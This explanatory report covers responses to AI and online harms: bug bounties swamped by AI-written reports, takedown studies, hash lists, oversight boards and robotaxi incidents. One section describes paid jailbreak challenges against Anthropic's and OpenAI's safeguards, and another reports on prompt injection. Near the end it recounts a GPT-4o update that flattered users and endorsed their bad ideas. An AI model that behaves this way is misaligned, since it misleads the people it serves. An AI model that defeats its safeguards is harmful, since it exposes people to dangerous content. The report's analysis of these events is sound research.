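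The change is clearest in curl's records. Its bounty began in April 2019. Of the first 477 reports, 15.4 percent were confirmed vulnerabilities, 19.4 percent were ordinary bugs and 65.3 percent were neither. The median first response time was under an hour, and the team typically took 36 hours to confirm a vulnerability. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5 percent. Shortly before the bounty ended, curl received seven reports in sixteen hours, none of them a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

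| Period | Rewards | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Paid | About six a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | Paid | About two a week by July | Under 5% |
| From March 2026 | None | Rising to more than one a day | About 15–16% |

The false reports subsided, but the total did not stay low. Curl moved its reporting to GitHub, found the tools there inadequate and returned to HackerOne in March. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the confirmed share then recovered while the number of reports doubled again, nearly all of them written with AI. He describes the strain of handling them in *The pressure*. Each genuine flaw needs a patch, an investigation of when it entered the code and a public notice, so the bottleneck moved from triage to repair.

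Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money. But HackerOne dates the arrival of mass AI-written reports to February 2026, when more capable models came out, so better tools may explain much of the improvement. Curl changed its policy at almost the same time, so its figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects. The problem also varied between projects. In the year before curl stopped paying, the number of reports to comparable programs such as Ruby and Rails was mostly flat or slightly down.

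### The freezes of 2026

The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions on 27 March because people using AI were finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that this ended the project's rewards. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, relied on the fund and had no money of its own. The fund had supported many small bounties, so its pause stopped payments at projects that had not chosen to end them.

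Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and that most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. Splunk reports that Superthread closed its program and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one.

Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, reports that Google complained in March about reports that invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw or described real coding mistakes in places no attacker could reach. Google then demanded stronger proof and dropped some of the lower rewards. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its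 open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid, though it gave no percentage. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of its open-source software and promises an update in early 2027.

Curl tried a shorter break, accepting no vulnerability reports from the public in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and says no emergency arose and paying customers still received support. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether attackers benefited. In a later post, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, he announced that 22 flaws were awaiting publication, one of them severe enough for the team to bring its next release forward to 14 October.

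### Filters and the people they exclude

A reputation gate admits only people with a good record. HackerOne's Signal score is the average reputation a researcher has earned per report, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its team could handle, and began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0. At first, newcomers could still submit a few reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that from 19 February, people with no score had to contact the team through a chat service instead.

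Such a gate shuts out the newcomers whom Maillart and colleagues consider essential. It reduces false reports but also causes more vulnerabilities to be missed, and nobody can tell how many because the missing reports are never submitted. A gate that only penalises bad records admits newcomers, but it also lets offenders return under new accounts. HackerOne now requires proof of identity before anyone can submit to a paid program. That makes new accounts harder to obtain but may also deter researchers who need to stay anonymous.

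A refundable deposit would put part of the cost of a false report on its sender. With a deposit D, submitting pays only if p × R > c + (1 − p) × D. Take a report with a 1 percent chance (p) of earning $1,220 (R) that costs $5 (c) to produce. Without a deposit it is worth sending, because the expected reward of $12.20 exceeds the $5 cost. A $20 deposit raises the expected cost to about $25, so sending the report would lose money on average. A skilled researcher with a 50 percent chance would expect to lose only $10 on the deposit against an expected reward of $610. Curl nevertheless rejected the idea. Stenberg argues that international payments, refunds and disputes would create work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Deposits would also be of little use where no reward is offered, since few people would pay a deposit to help a project for free.

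Requiring proof makes reports easier to judge. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes Google's demand for evidence such as a reproduction of the flaw in its automated testing system. XBOW, whose AI tool for finding flaws topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 vulnerabilities, also requires proof before it submits a report. Its leader says ordinary programs, not language models, check each finding (NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*). Requiring proof also excludes people who notice something dangerous but cannot build a demonstration.

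AI can also do some of the triage. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, says HackerOne's agents process close to half of all reports and close obvious spam and duplicates at least as accurately as its analysts do. The platform received 130 percent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By October it was processing about 2.4 times as many as a year before, and it validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours. Lee runs operations at HackerOne, which sells this service, and does not say how often the agents wrongly close genuine reports. A researcher can send a closed report back to a human by commenting on it, which limits the damage from these mistakes if the researcher is persistent.

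### Paying for ways around AI safeguards

OpenAI's first bounty, launched in 2023, covered ordinary security flaws and excluded ways of getting its models to produce forbidden content. Developers have since paid for some of these "jailbreaks". In 2024 Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 to defeat new filters around one of its models. To win, a tester had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten questions on a list of dangerous topics. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months and that none succeeded. But the filters also blocked so many harmless requests that they were impractical to use.

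Anthropic then built a version that blocked far fewer harmless requests and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Over that week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, an average of about $15 per hour spent, although most participants earned nothing. The filters and rules differed between the two trials, so participants' success in the second does not show how much protection Anthropic lost by blocking fewer requests.

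In 2025 OpenAI offered vetted researchers $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards on ChatGPT's agent, and repeated the offer for GPT-5. Participants had to sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders learn the results only if OpenAI publishes them.

Fixing the questions in advance makes triage much easier, because an attempt either answers them in enough detail or fails. This avoids the arguments over severity that coordinators of AI flaws face. But it also limits the bounty to harms the developer has already thought of.

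Security flaws in AI products fit ordinary bounties better. HackerOne (2025) reported that organisations' adoption of programs covering AI rose 270 percent, and that reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, rose 540 percent. Google created a separate AI bounty in 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

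### Harms outside every scope

Companies pay bounties only for the kinds of problems they want reported. In early 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when that answer was already online. This limit is sensible for a company that pays per report. But AI often does damage by making existing harms cheaper to commit, such as fraud or fake nudes, and a rule like this offers no reward for reporting them.

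A bug bounty would probably not have covered Grok's images either. xAI had rated the risk of sexualised deepfakes as low, and a company has little reason to pay for reports of risks it considers minor. Having more people look for the problem would have added little anyway, because users were making the images in public. Most of the victims were not customers xAI stood to lose, which weakened its incentive to look for the problem in advance.

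Some harms are impossible to prove with a single report. A hiring system that slightly favours one group shows its bias only across thousands of decisions, which an outsider usually cannot see. A bounty also cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

An outside funder could pay for reports that companies do not want. Mozilla's 0DIN already buys reports of flaws in other companies' AI models, and a government could do the same for harms such as the use of AI to undress strangers in photographs. The funder would need its own staff to judge reports, and it could not make a developer act on them. It also could not offer safe harbour on the developer's behalf, so researchers would still risk a lawsuit or a closed account unless the developer agreed to protect them or the law did.

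## Takedown on platforms, shared hash lists and safety councils

A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online can send the website hosting it a notice asking for its removal, and the host decides what to do. Researchers have measured the speed of this process, called notice and takedown, for nearly two decades.

### From notice to removal

Hosts are generally not liable for what their customers post until somebody tells them about it. After that, a host that does nothing may face a lawsuit. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 sets out the steps for copyright complaints. The owner sends a notice that includes a declaration under penalty of perjury, and the host must remove the material "expeditiously". The customer can answer with a counter-notice, giving their name and accepting a court's authority. The host must then restore the material after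 10 to 14 days unless the dispute has gone to court.

Hosts that fear liability may remove content without checking whether a complaint is valid. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes two tests of this. In 2003 Oxford researchers posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) with a British and an American host, then falsely complained that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers were unwilling to make, so the text stayed up. A year later a Dutch group repeated the test with an 1871 tract on ten Dutch hosts, and seven removed it, taking between three hours and three days. Neither group posed as the customer to contest the complaint, so the tests show only how hosts treat uncontested claims.

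### How long harmful sites stay up

Moore and Clayton compared removal times for several kinds of illegal site in 2007 and early 2008. Half the rows in the table below cover phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. The removal times are counted from when anyone in their data first knew of a site, so they leave out the time before detection. A median of zero hours means that more than half of the sites had vanished before the researchers could check them.

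| Content | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean life (hours) | Median life (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web space | The imitated company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web space | Nobody at the imitated company, which did not know of the site | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Phishing on hijacked computers | The imitated company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on "fast-flux" networks | Banks and their contractors | 314 | 96.1 | 25.5 |
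| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308.2 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies on a fast-flux network | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

A fast-flux network hides a site behind many hijacked computers and keeps switching between them, sometimes every 20 minutes. Phishing sites that used this technique lasted much longer than other phishing sites, but pharmacies that used it lasted 14 times longer than those phishing sites. Moore and Clayton conclude that the motivation of whoever wants a site removed matters far more than the attacker's technology or the law. No statute told hosts how to handle phishing notices, and courts almost never got involved.

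Another of their examples comes close to an experiment. In October 2007 criminals recruited money launderers through seven sites that imitated a real firm, Draper Investment. All seven disappeared at about noon on the same day, after at most 62 hours, probably because the firm had complained. Eight days later the same design returned under the name of an invented company. With no real firm behind the name to complain, those sites lasted 214 hours on average.

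Banks did not pursue the recruitment sites, although the launderers recruited there helped move their customers' money. Each bank would have paid for a removal that might mainly help its competitors. Models of best-shot tasks predict this kind of free riding.

Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet websites hosting them lasted 30 days on average, more than 150 times as long as phishing sites known to the company they impersonated. Moore and Clayton attribute this to the division of responsibility by country. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, wrote directly to British hosts and expected removal within two days. When a site was abroad, it told the police or a partner hotline there and did nothing more, because contacting foreign hosts would be "treading on other people's toes". A national police agency might then pass the report to a local force, which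 would contact the host. Several organizations therefore had to act in turn, whereas a bank's contractor could write directly to a host in any country.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not know how criminals hosted the abuse images, which may have been technically harder to remove. Police may also have left some sites up to collect evidence. Removal was often temporary. Within 24 weeks, images reappeared on 41 percent of the abuse sites, and attackers broke back into about 22 percent of the hijacked computers they had used for phishing.

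### Firms that kept their lists to themselves

The table's gap between known and unknown phishing sites puzzled Moore and Clayton, since the firms that banks hire to remove such sites claimed to need only a few hours. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) explains the gap using six months of data from two such firms and other sources. One firm often knew of a site that imitated a bank that had hired the other. It had no reason to act and did not tell the other firm, so the site stayed up.

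*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the researchers' group blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the firm responsible for removing them never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned late. The researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk, but they used lists from only two firms and a model they call "rough and ready". According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the firm under contract missed more than a third of the pages that imitated its client banks.

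Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* explains a proposal for takedown firms to exchange raw lists of phishing sites. Each firm would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients and check them itself, so none would have to trust a rival's judgment. Anti-virus companies had been exchanging samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown firm Cyveillance, objected in a comment that the best firms spend heavily on detection and would leave the market if they had to give the results to weaker competitors. Cyveillance had a commercial interest in the matter, but the objection is sound, though it would be much weaker if the banks, which gained most from sharing, paid for the exchange.

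AI developers could exchange raw reports of phrases that defeat safeguards in the same way, without first agreeing on what counts as a flaw.

### Intimate images before the 48-hour duty

A person shown in a fake nude is as motivated as any bank to get content removed but has no contractor to do it, so the host's own incentives matter more. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used an image generator to make realistic nude pictures of five fictional people and posted 50 of them from ten new accounts. They reported 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright breaches, then monitored the posts for three weeks.

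X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 images reported for nudity and took no action against their accounts. If each nudity report had the same independent chance of success, zero removals out of 25 would be unlikely unless that chance was below about 11 percent.

This result complicates Moore and Clayton's claim that law matters little. The complainants, platform and type of picture were the same, and only the legal basis of the report differed. Ignoring a copyright notice could expose X to a lawsuit, while ignoring a report of nudity broke no federal law at the time. A host has its own reasons to remove a phishing page, but a platform that allows adult content may need the threat of a penalty before it treats nudity reports as urgent. The difference may also arise because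 a copyright notice is a sworn claim in a standard form, whereas a reviewer of a nudity report has to work out whether the person consented. The study covered only one platform and pictures that few people saw.

Copyright notices work much less well on the rest of the web. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed 1,564 notices about intimate images, covering 70,502 web addresses. Hosts had removed 4 percent of the addresses after 48 hours and fewer than half after 60 days. Google did somewhat better at dropping them from its search results, but the paper gives 11.7 as both the percentage dropped within 48 hours and the median number of days it took, so one of the figures may be an error. Most of these notices came from performers protecting their income. In a larger set of notices from 2012 to 2024, the sites that victims of non-commercial abuse reported most often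 were small.

Copyright law also fits the problem badly. The photographer owns the copyright, and the photographer is sometimes the abuser. A takedown notice discloses the complainant's name and contact details to the person who posted the picture. A woman whose face somebody has put on a generated body may have no claim unless she took the original photograph.

### What has changed since May 2026

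The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives reports of non-consensual intimate images the legal force that only copyright notices had before. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to offer a way to request removal, take down reported images within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation, so ignoring the 25 nudity reports in the X audit could cost up to about $1.3 million.

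All the major platforms have set up takedown request systems, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), though advocates expect strong compliance to require lawsuits. Some systems are easier to find than others. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that Reddit handles fake and real images through the same reporting steps, while Instagram's app had a small note at the bottom of a screen that led to a form outside the app.

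The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline or offer no way to request removal. It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools and appeared to have no removal process. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with instructions for people who had received no answer within 48 hours. Federal authorities have seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for spreading AI-made sexual images, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by the campaign group NCOSE. A seizure takes down a whole site and does not depend on the 48-hour removal duty.

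By early December 2026, no case against a platform over that duty and no measurement of removal times under it appeared to be public. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn asks companies to add the Act to their regular transparency reports. Repeating the X audit would be another easy test, since the 2024 results provide a baseline. Until one of these happens, the known effects of the law are new forms, a complaint channel and the threat of fines.

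Sites that ignore the law are harder to deal with. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that activity on other deepfake forums rose after the House of Representatives passed the Act and the largest such site, MrDeepfakes, closed. One of these forums appears not to honour any removal requests. The study predates the duty on platforms to remove content, so it cannot show whether fines would change this.

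The deadline also comes late for a picture that spreads quickly. Qiwei and colleagues cite research finding that online information often reaches saturation within 30 hours, and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours. A platform could obey the law and remove a picture only after most of its audience had seen it. Late removal would still help the woman in the picture, because an employer or a classmate could otherwise find it years later.

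### How hash lists work

A hash list can almost eliminate the delay in removing copies. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta in December 2021, helps adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. The person selects the picture on their own phone or computer, where software calculates its digital fingerprint, or hash. The software sends only the hash to StopNCII, so the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Pornhub. Each company compares it with what its users upload, checks any match against its own rules, and decides whether to remove the picture.

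For photographs the software uses PDQ, a method that Facebook published in 2019. It shrinks a picture, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as 256 ones and zeros. Two pictures usually count as a match if at most 31 digits differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128, so accidental matches are rare. Saving the file in another format changes few digits, but cropping or rotating the picture can change many. Qiwei and colleagues note that people can easily upload edited versions that escape detection. A company could catch more of these edits by accepting up to 60 differences, but it would also get more false alarms.

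Newly generated images are a bigger gap. If someone asks an image generator for another fake of the same woman in a different pose, the new image's fingerprint won't match the old one's, so somebody must find and report it before any list can include it. Suppose a harasser makes 50 different fakes and posts each on 20 sites that use the same list. Once someone has reported one copy of each, matching can remove the other 950 posts. If the harasser instead posts 1,000 different fakes once each, matching removes nothing. The flood of Grok images was much closer to the second case, because users kept asking for new pictures.

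The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a similar list for terrorist material. When a member finds a propaganda video, for example, it adds the video's hash to the list with a label for the type of content, and other members can search their own services for matches. They receive the hash but not the video, and each decides what to do with a match.

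The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 showed the uses and limits of the shared hash list. The gunman broadcast for 17 minutes on Facebook. By Facebook's account, the first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, and about 4,000 people had seen the video before the company removed it. As people re-uploaded it, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies during upload and removed another 300,000 after they were posted, all within 24 hours. Because users had altered the video, Facebook shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions.

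GIFCT then created a protocol for alerting its members while an attack is still unfolding. It was first used that October, after a gunman in Halle, Germany, streamed his attack on Twitch. About 2,200 people watched the recording in the 30 minutes before Twitch removed it. The numbers are much smaller than for Christchurch, but the video also attracted less attention to begin with, so the protocol may not be the reason. A hash list works better against a terrorist video than against an AI-made nude, because everyone who spreads the video is copying the same original.

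### One wrong entry

A mistaken entry in a hash list affects every copy of an image, whereas a moderator's mistake affects one post. In 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and its systems deleted it wherever they found it, including from this user's page 16 months after the post. Of the 215 people who appealed against deletions of the cartoon, 98 percent won. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until its Oversight Board took up the case in 2022.

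That bank belonged to a single company, but in a shared list the same error would reach every member. A user who won an appeal on one platform would still lose the post on the others. Members can limit the damage by having a person check each match, but this takes time, which the list was meant to save. A simple safeguard would be to suspend an entry automatically after, for example, five successful appeals, and to notify every member.

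StopNCII has a version of this problem because it never sees the pictures, so it cannot tell an intimate photograph from a news photograph that a politician wants to suppress. Each platform has to check the picture after a match. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, since it lets victims use the service without showing anyone the picture.

### Councils that advise and councils that decide

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in February 2016 with about 40 outside organisations, including groups working on child safety, harassment and free speech. The members gave unpaid advice on policies and new products but had no say over individual posts. By late 2022 the council had about 100 members. Twitter dissolved it by email on 12 December, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company and shortly before a scheduled meeting. A company can end an advisory council like this whenever it no longer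 wants the advice. AI developers have begun to create similar bodies. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which also leaves decisions to the company.

Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts. Meta funds the board through a trust meant to keep its members independent, and the board took its first cases in late 2020. Users who have lost an appeal inside Meta can ask the board to review the decision, and Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a few that raise wider questions. For each case, a panel of five members hears from experts and the public, then drafts a decision for the whole board to approve. Meta must carry out the decision on that post within seven days. It must also respond to the board's recommendations about its rules, but it doesn't have to follow them.

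| Year | Appeals to the board | Decisions | Share that overturned Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1.3 million | 12 | 75% |
| 2023 | About 400,000 | More than 50 | About 90% |

These figures come from the board's annual reports. Even in 2023, the board decided roughly one appeal in 8,000. The increase came partly from short decisions in cases where Meta admitted its mistake as soon as the board chose them. These decisions also raised the overturn rate.

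Meta's Oversight Board has 90 days to decide an ordinary case. Its rules allow urgent decisions in as little as 48 hours, but its first ones, in December 2023, took 12 days. They concerned two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas that Meta had removed and later restored. A harm that doubles every four days would grow eightfold in 12 days.

Its case on AI-made nudes shows how these timescales interact. In April 2024 the board took up two fake images of famous women, one Indian and one American. A user had reported the Indian woman's picture on Instagram, but Meta automatically closed the report and then the appeal because nobody had reviewed either within 48 hours. It removed the picture only after the board chose the case. Meta had deleted the American woman's picture from Facebook quickly because the image was already in its bank, where Meta had added it after seeing press coverage.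 The board pointed out that most victims are not famous and cannot count on journalists to notice them. It published its decision on 25 July, 100 days after announcing the case.

Even on a faster timetable, the board would not be useful in the first hours of such a wave, because its members work part-time and its purpose is to deliberate and take public comments. Councils are better suited to the period between waves, when they can find out why a platform closes reports without reading them and press it to stop. They could also examine an AI developer's rules and press for changes. But xAI had rated the risk of people being undressed in photographs as low, so a council that waited for the company to raise problems would probably not have heard about it.

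### How often platforms remove the wrong thing

Meta has published a rare estimate of its own false alarms. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of items every day in December 2024 and that one or two in ten may have been mistakes. Meta then relaxed several rules and raised the confidence threshold for automated deletions. In May 2025 it reported about half as many mistakes in the United States as in late 2024. Over the same period, violent content's share of Facebook views rose from between 0.06 and 0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. The change reduced false alarms and probably increased misses, as the theory predicts, although news events can also affect how much violent content people see.

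The other common measure is how often an outside reviewer overturns a platform's decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has up to 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform. The European Commission counted more than 1,800 such disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platforms in 52 percent of the cases they closed. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, reported an overturn rate above three-quarters for its first 1,500 or so decisions. That figure includes cases the platform lost by default because it did not supply the post.

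These overturn rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of ordinary decisions, because people mostly dispute the ones that look wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2 percent of the removals are mistakes. If people whose posts were wrongly removed are 49 times as likely to complain as the others, half of all complaints will be justified. An overturn rate of 52 percent could therefore occur with an error rate of 2 percent or 20 percent. The error rate can only be measured by reviewing a random sample of removals.

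The TAKE IT DOWN Act could lead to more wrongful removals that nobody counts. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that the Act has no equivalent of the DMCA's counter-notice and no process for restoring removed material. A platform has 48 hours to decide and may be fined for wrongly keeping a picture, but faces no equivalent penalty for wrongly deleting one. Given how the Dutch hosts behaved, some platforms will probably delete on request. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns of abusive requests, such as from people who want to suppress lawful material. Temporary removal with a right to object within, say, two weeks would protect victims almost as well and let platforms correct these mistakes.

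Pressure to act quickly can also leave real harms in place. After Ofcom opened its investigation, X agreed to targets for reviewing reports of suspected illegal content sooner. In October 2026, Ofcom said that X had met them, according to its first quarterly report, but that serious concerns remained about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, The News International reported. A platform can meet targets for review speed by quickly rejecting reports it should have upheld.

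## Where a harm can be stopped: developers, operators and open models

A platform can delete a fake image from its own site, but it cannot stop someone from making another one elsewhere. One company can stop some harms for everyone, but other harms have no such chokepoint. If having a chokepoint determines how fast a harm ends, it may matter more than whether the regulator is central or distributed.

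### Robotaxis and deepfakes

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving car incidents, a harm that has a chokepoint, with deepfakes, which do not have one. It covers 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors build from news reports.

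The study adjusted the incident counts in three ways. News reports can appear long after an event, 170 days later on average for self-driving cars, so the study estimated how many recent incidents had not yet been reported and raised the latest counts. It also allowed for how much people use each technology, because twice as many cars will have more crashes even if each car is as safe as before. For cars, it measured use by the autonomous miles that companies must report to California. Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so it estimated use from the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Finally, it used Google searches for "deepfake" to allow for changes in press attention.

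In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests within days, several states tightened their rules, and self-driving incidents returned to their usual level within 12 months. Deepfake incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, until the data ended. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, and they responded when regulators contacted them. Users had copied the deepfake programs thousands of times before any government responded.

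The explanation is plausible, but the statistics support it only weakly. The mileage figures start in December 2020, so the fall after the Uber death can be measured only in incidents, not in incidents per mile. Uber's cars had stopped driving, which would reduce incidents even if the remaining cars were no safer. The database also has no self-driving incidents in 57 percent of months and never more than four in one month, so a return to the usual level can mean a return to zero. None of the 17 events tested in the paper, including the Uber death, preceded a statistically significant change.

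Press reports are also a poor guide to how many crashes happen. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with press-based counts from January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that people who know the industry need to interpret press-based counts.

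The finding that deepfakes never subsided depends partly on the statistical model. When the researchers divided the period more finely, the adjusted risk from February to September 2025 was back near its historical average, although the database was gaining a record 13 incidents a month. The adjusted figure fell because the deepfake programs had become so popular. The researchers leave open whether each program was doing less harm or their measure overstated the growth in use. They also link the rise of March 2022 to Roop and FaceFusion, but both programs came out in 2023, when the unadjusted number of incidents surged.

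Their evidence that platforms can act as chokepoints is even weaker. Deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and did not fall after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. But at that time the database recorded about one deepfake incident every four months, so the three-month periods before and after TikTok's change would typically each contain one incident or none.

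### The Cruise collision

The Cruise case is firmer evidence because California's mandatory reports cover it. Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In the table, NHTSA stands for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency.

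| Date | Day | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | 0 | Collision | |
| 16 October | 14 | Opens an investigation of Cruise cars' behaviour near pedestrians | NHTSA |
| 24 October | 22 | Suspends Cruise's driverless permits | California's motor vehicle department |
| 26 October | 24 | Stops all driverless service in the country | Cruise |
| 7 November | 36 | Recalls 950 cars to change their software | Cruise, under NHTSA's rules |
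| 30 September 2024 | 364 | Imposes a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports | NHTSA |

California could act with immediate effect because driverless cars need a state permit to run there. NHTSA issues no such permits, so it had to investigate first. The state's order covered only California, but Cruise stopped running driverless cars everywhere two days later.

The two regulators also checked each other's information. The California department said that the video Cruise showed the department's staff on 3 October did not include the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging. With only one regulator, the omission might have gone unnoticed for longer.

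After the suspension, Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, mainly because its cars were no longer driving. In the press-based data, however, self-driving risk appeared to rise because reporters were writing about Cruise, so anyone relying on news reports alone would have concluded that the suspension made things worse.

### When a known company acts slowly

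Tesla was as easy to find as Cruise and could change the software in its cars over the internet. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla did not recall the software until December 2023. The recall covered about two million cars, and in April 2024 the agency opened a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Tesla sells its cars to drivers who must supervise them, so no regulator had a permit to suspend.

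*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives broader reasons to doubt that a known company is enough to ensure a response. It examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, including 48 for which the database's editors had recorded a response. The same known organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response. Cases in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, four-fifths of them deepfakes, made up 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with a response. These shares imply that about 15 percent of the anonymous cases drew a response, compared with about 4 percent of cases with one known organisation.

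The responses recorded in this data seldom stopped the harm. Only about 3 percent of the reports that editors had tagged as responses were official statements from the organisation responsible. In deepfake cases, most were reactions from victims, parents and legislators. After fake nudes of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, for example, parents organised meetings and demanded more from the school, but the police could not recover the images. Such public anger can lead to new laws, but it does little to remove images that are already circulating.

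Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when they harm an organisation than when they harm individual users. Their sample is small and comes from the same press-based database as the robotaxi comparison. Still, this finding and the Tesla case give some reason to think that a chokepoint helps only if somebody has both the power and a motive to use it.

### The developer as first responder

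A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often act before any regulator starts an investigation. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. Users posted examples over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

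The response took about four days, but OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to prevent the harm. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests and user trials looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had a strong motive to act quickly because the flattery affected its own customers. xAI, whose image tool mostly hurt people who were not its customers, took 11 days to limit Grok.

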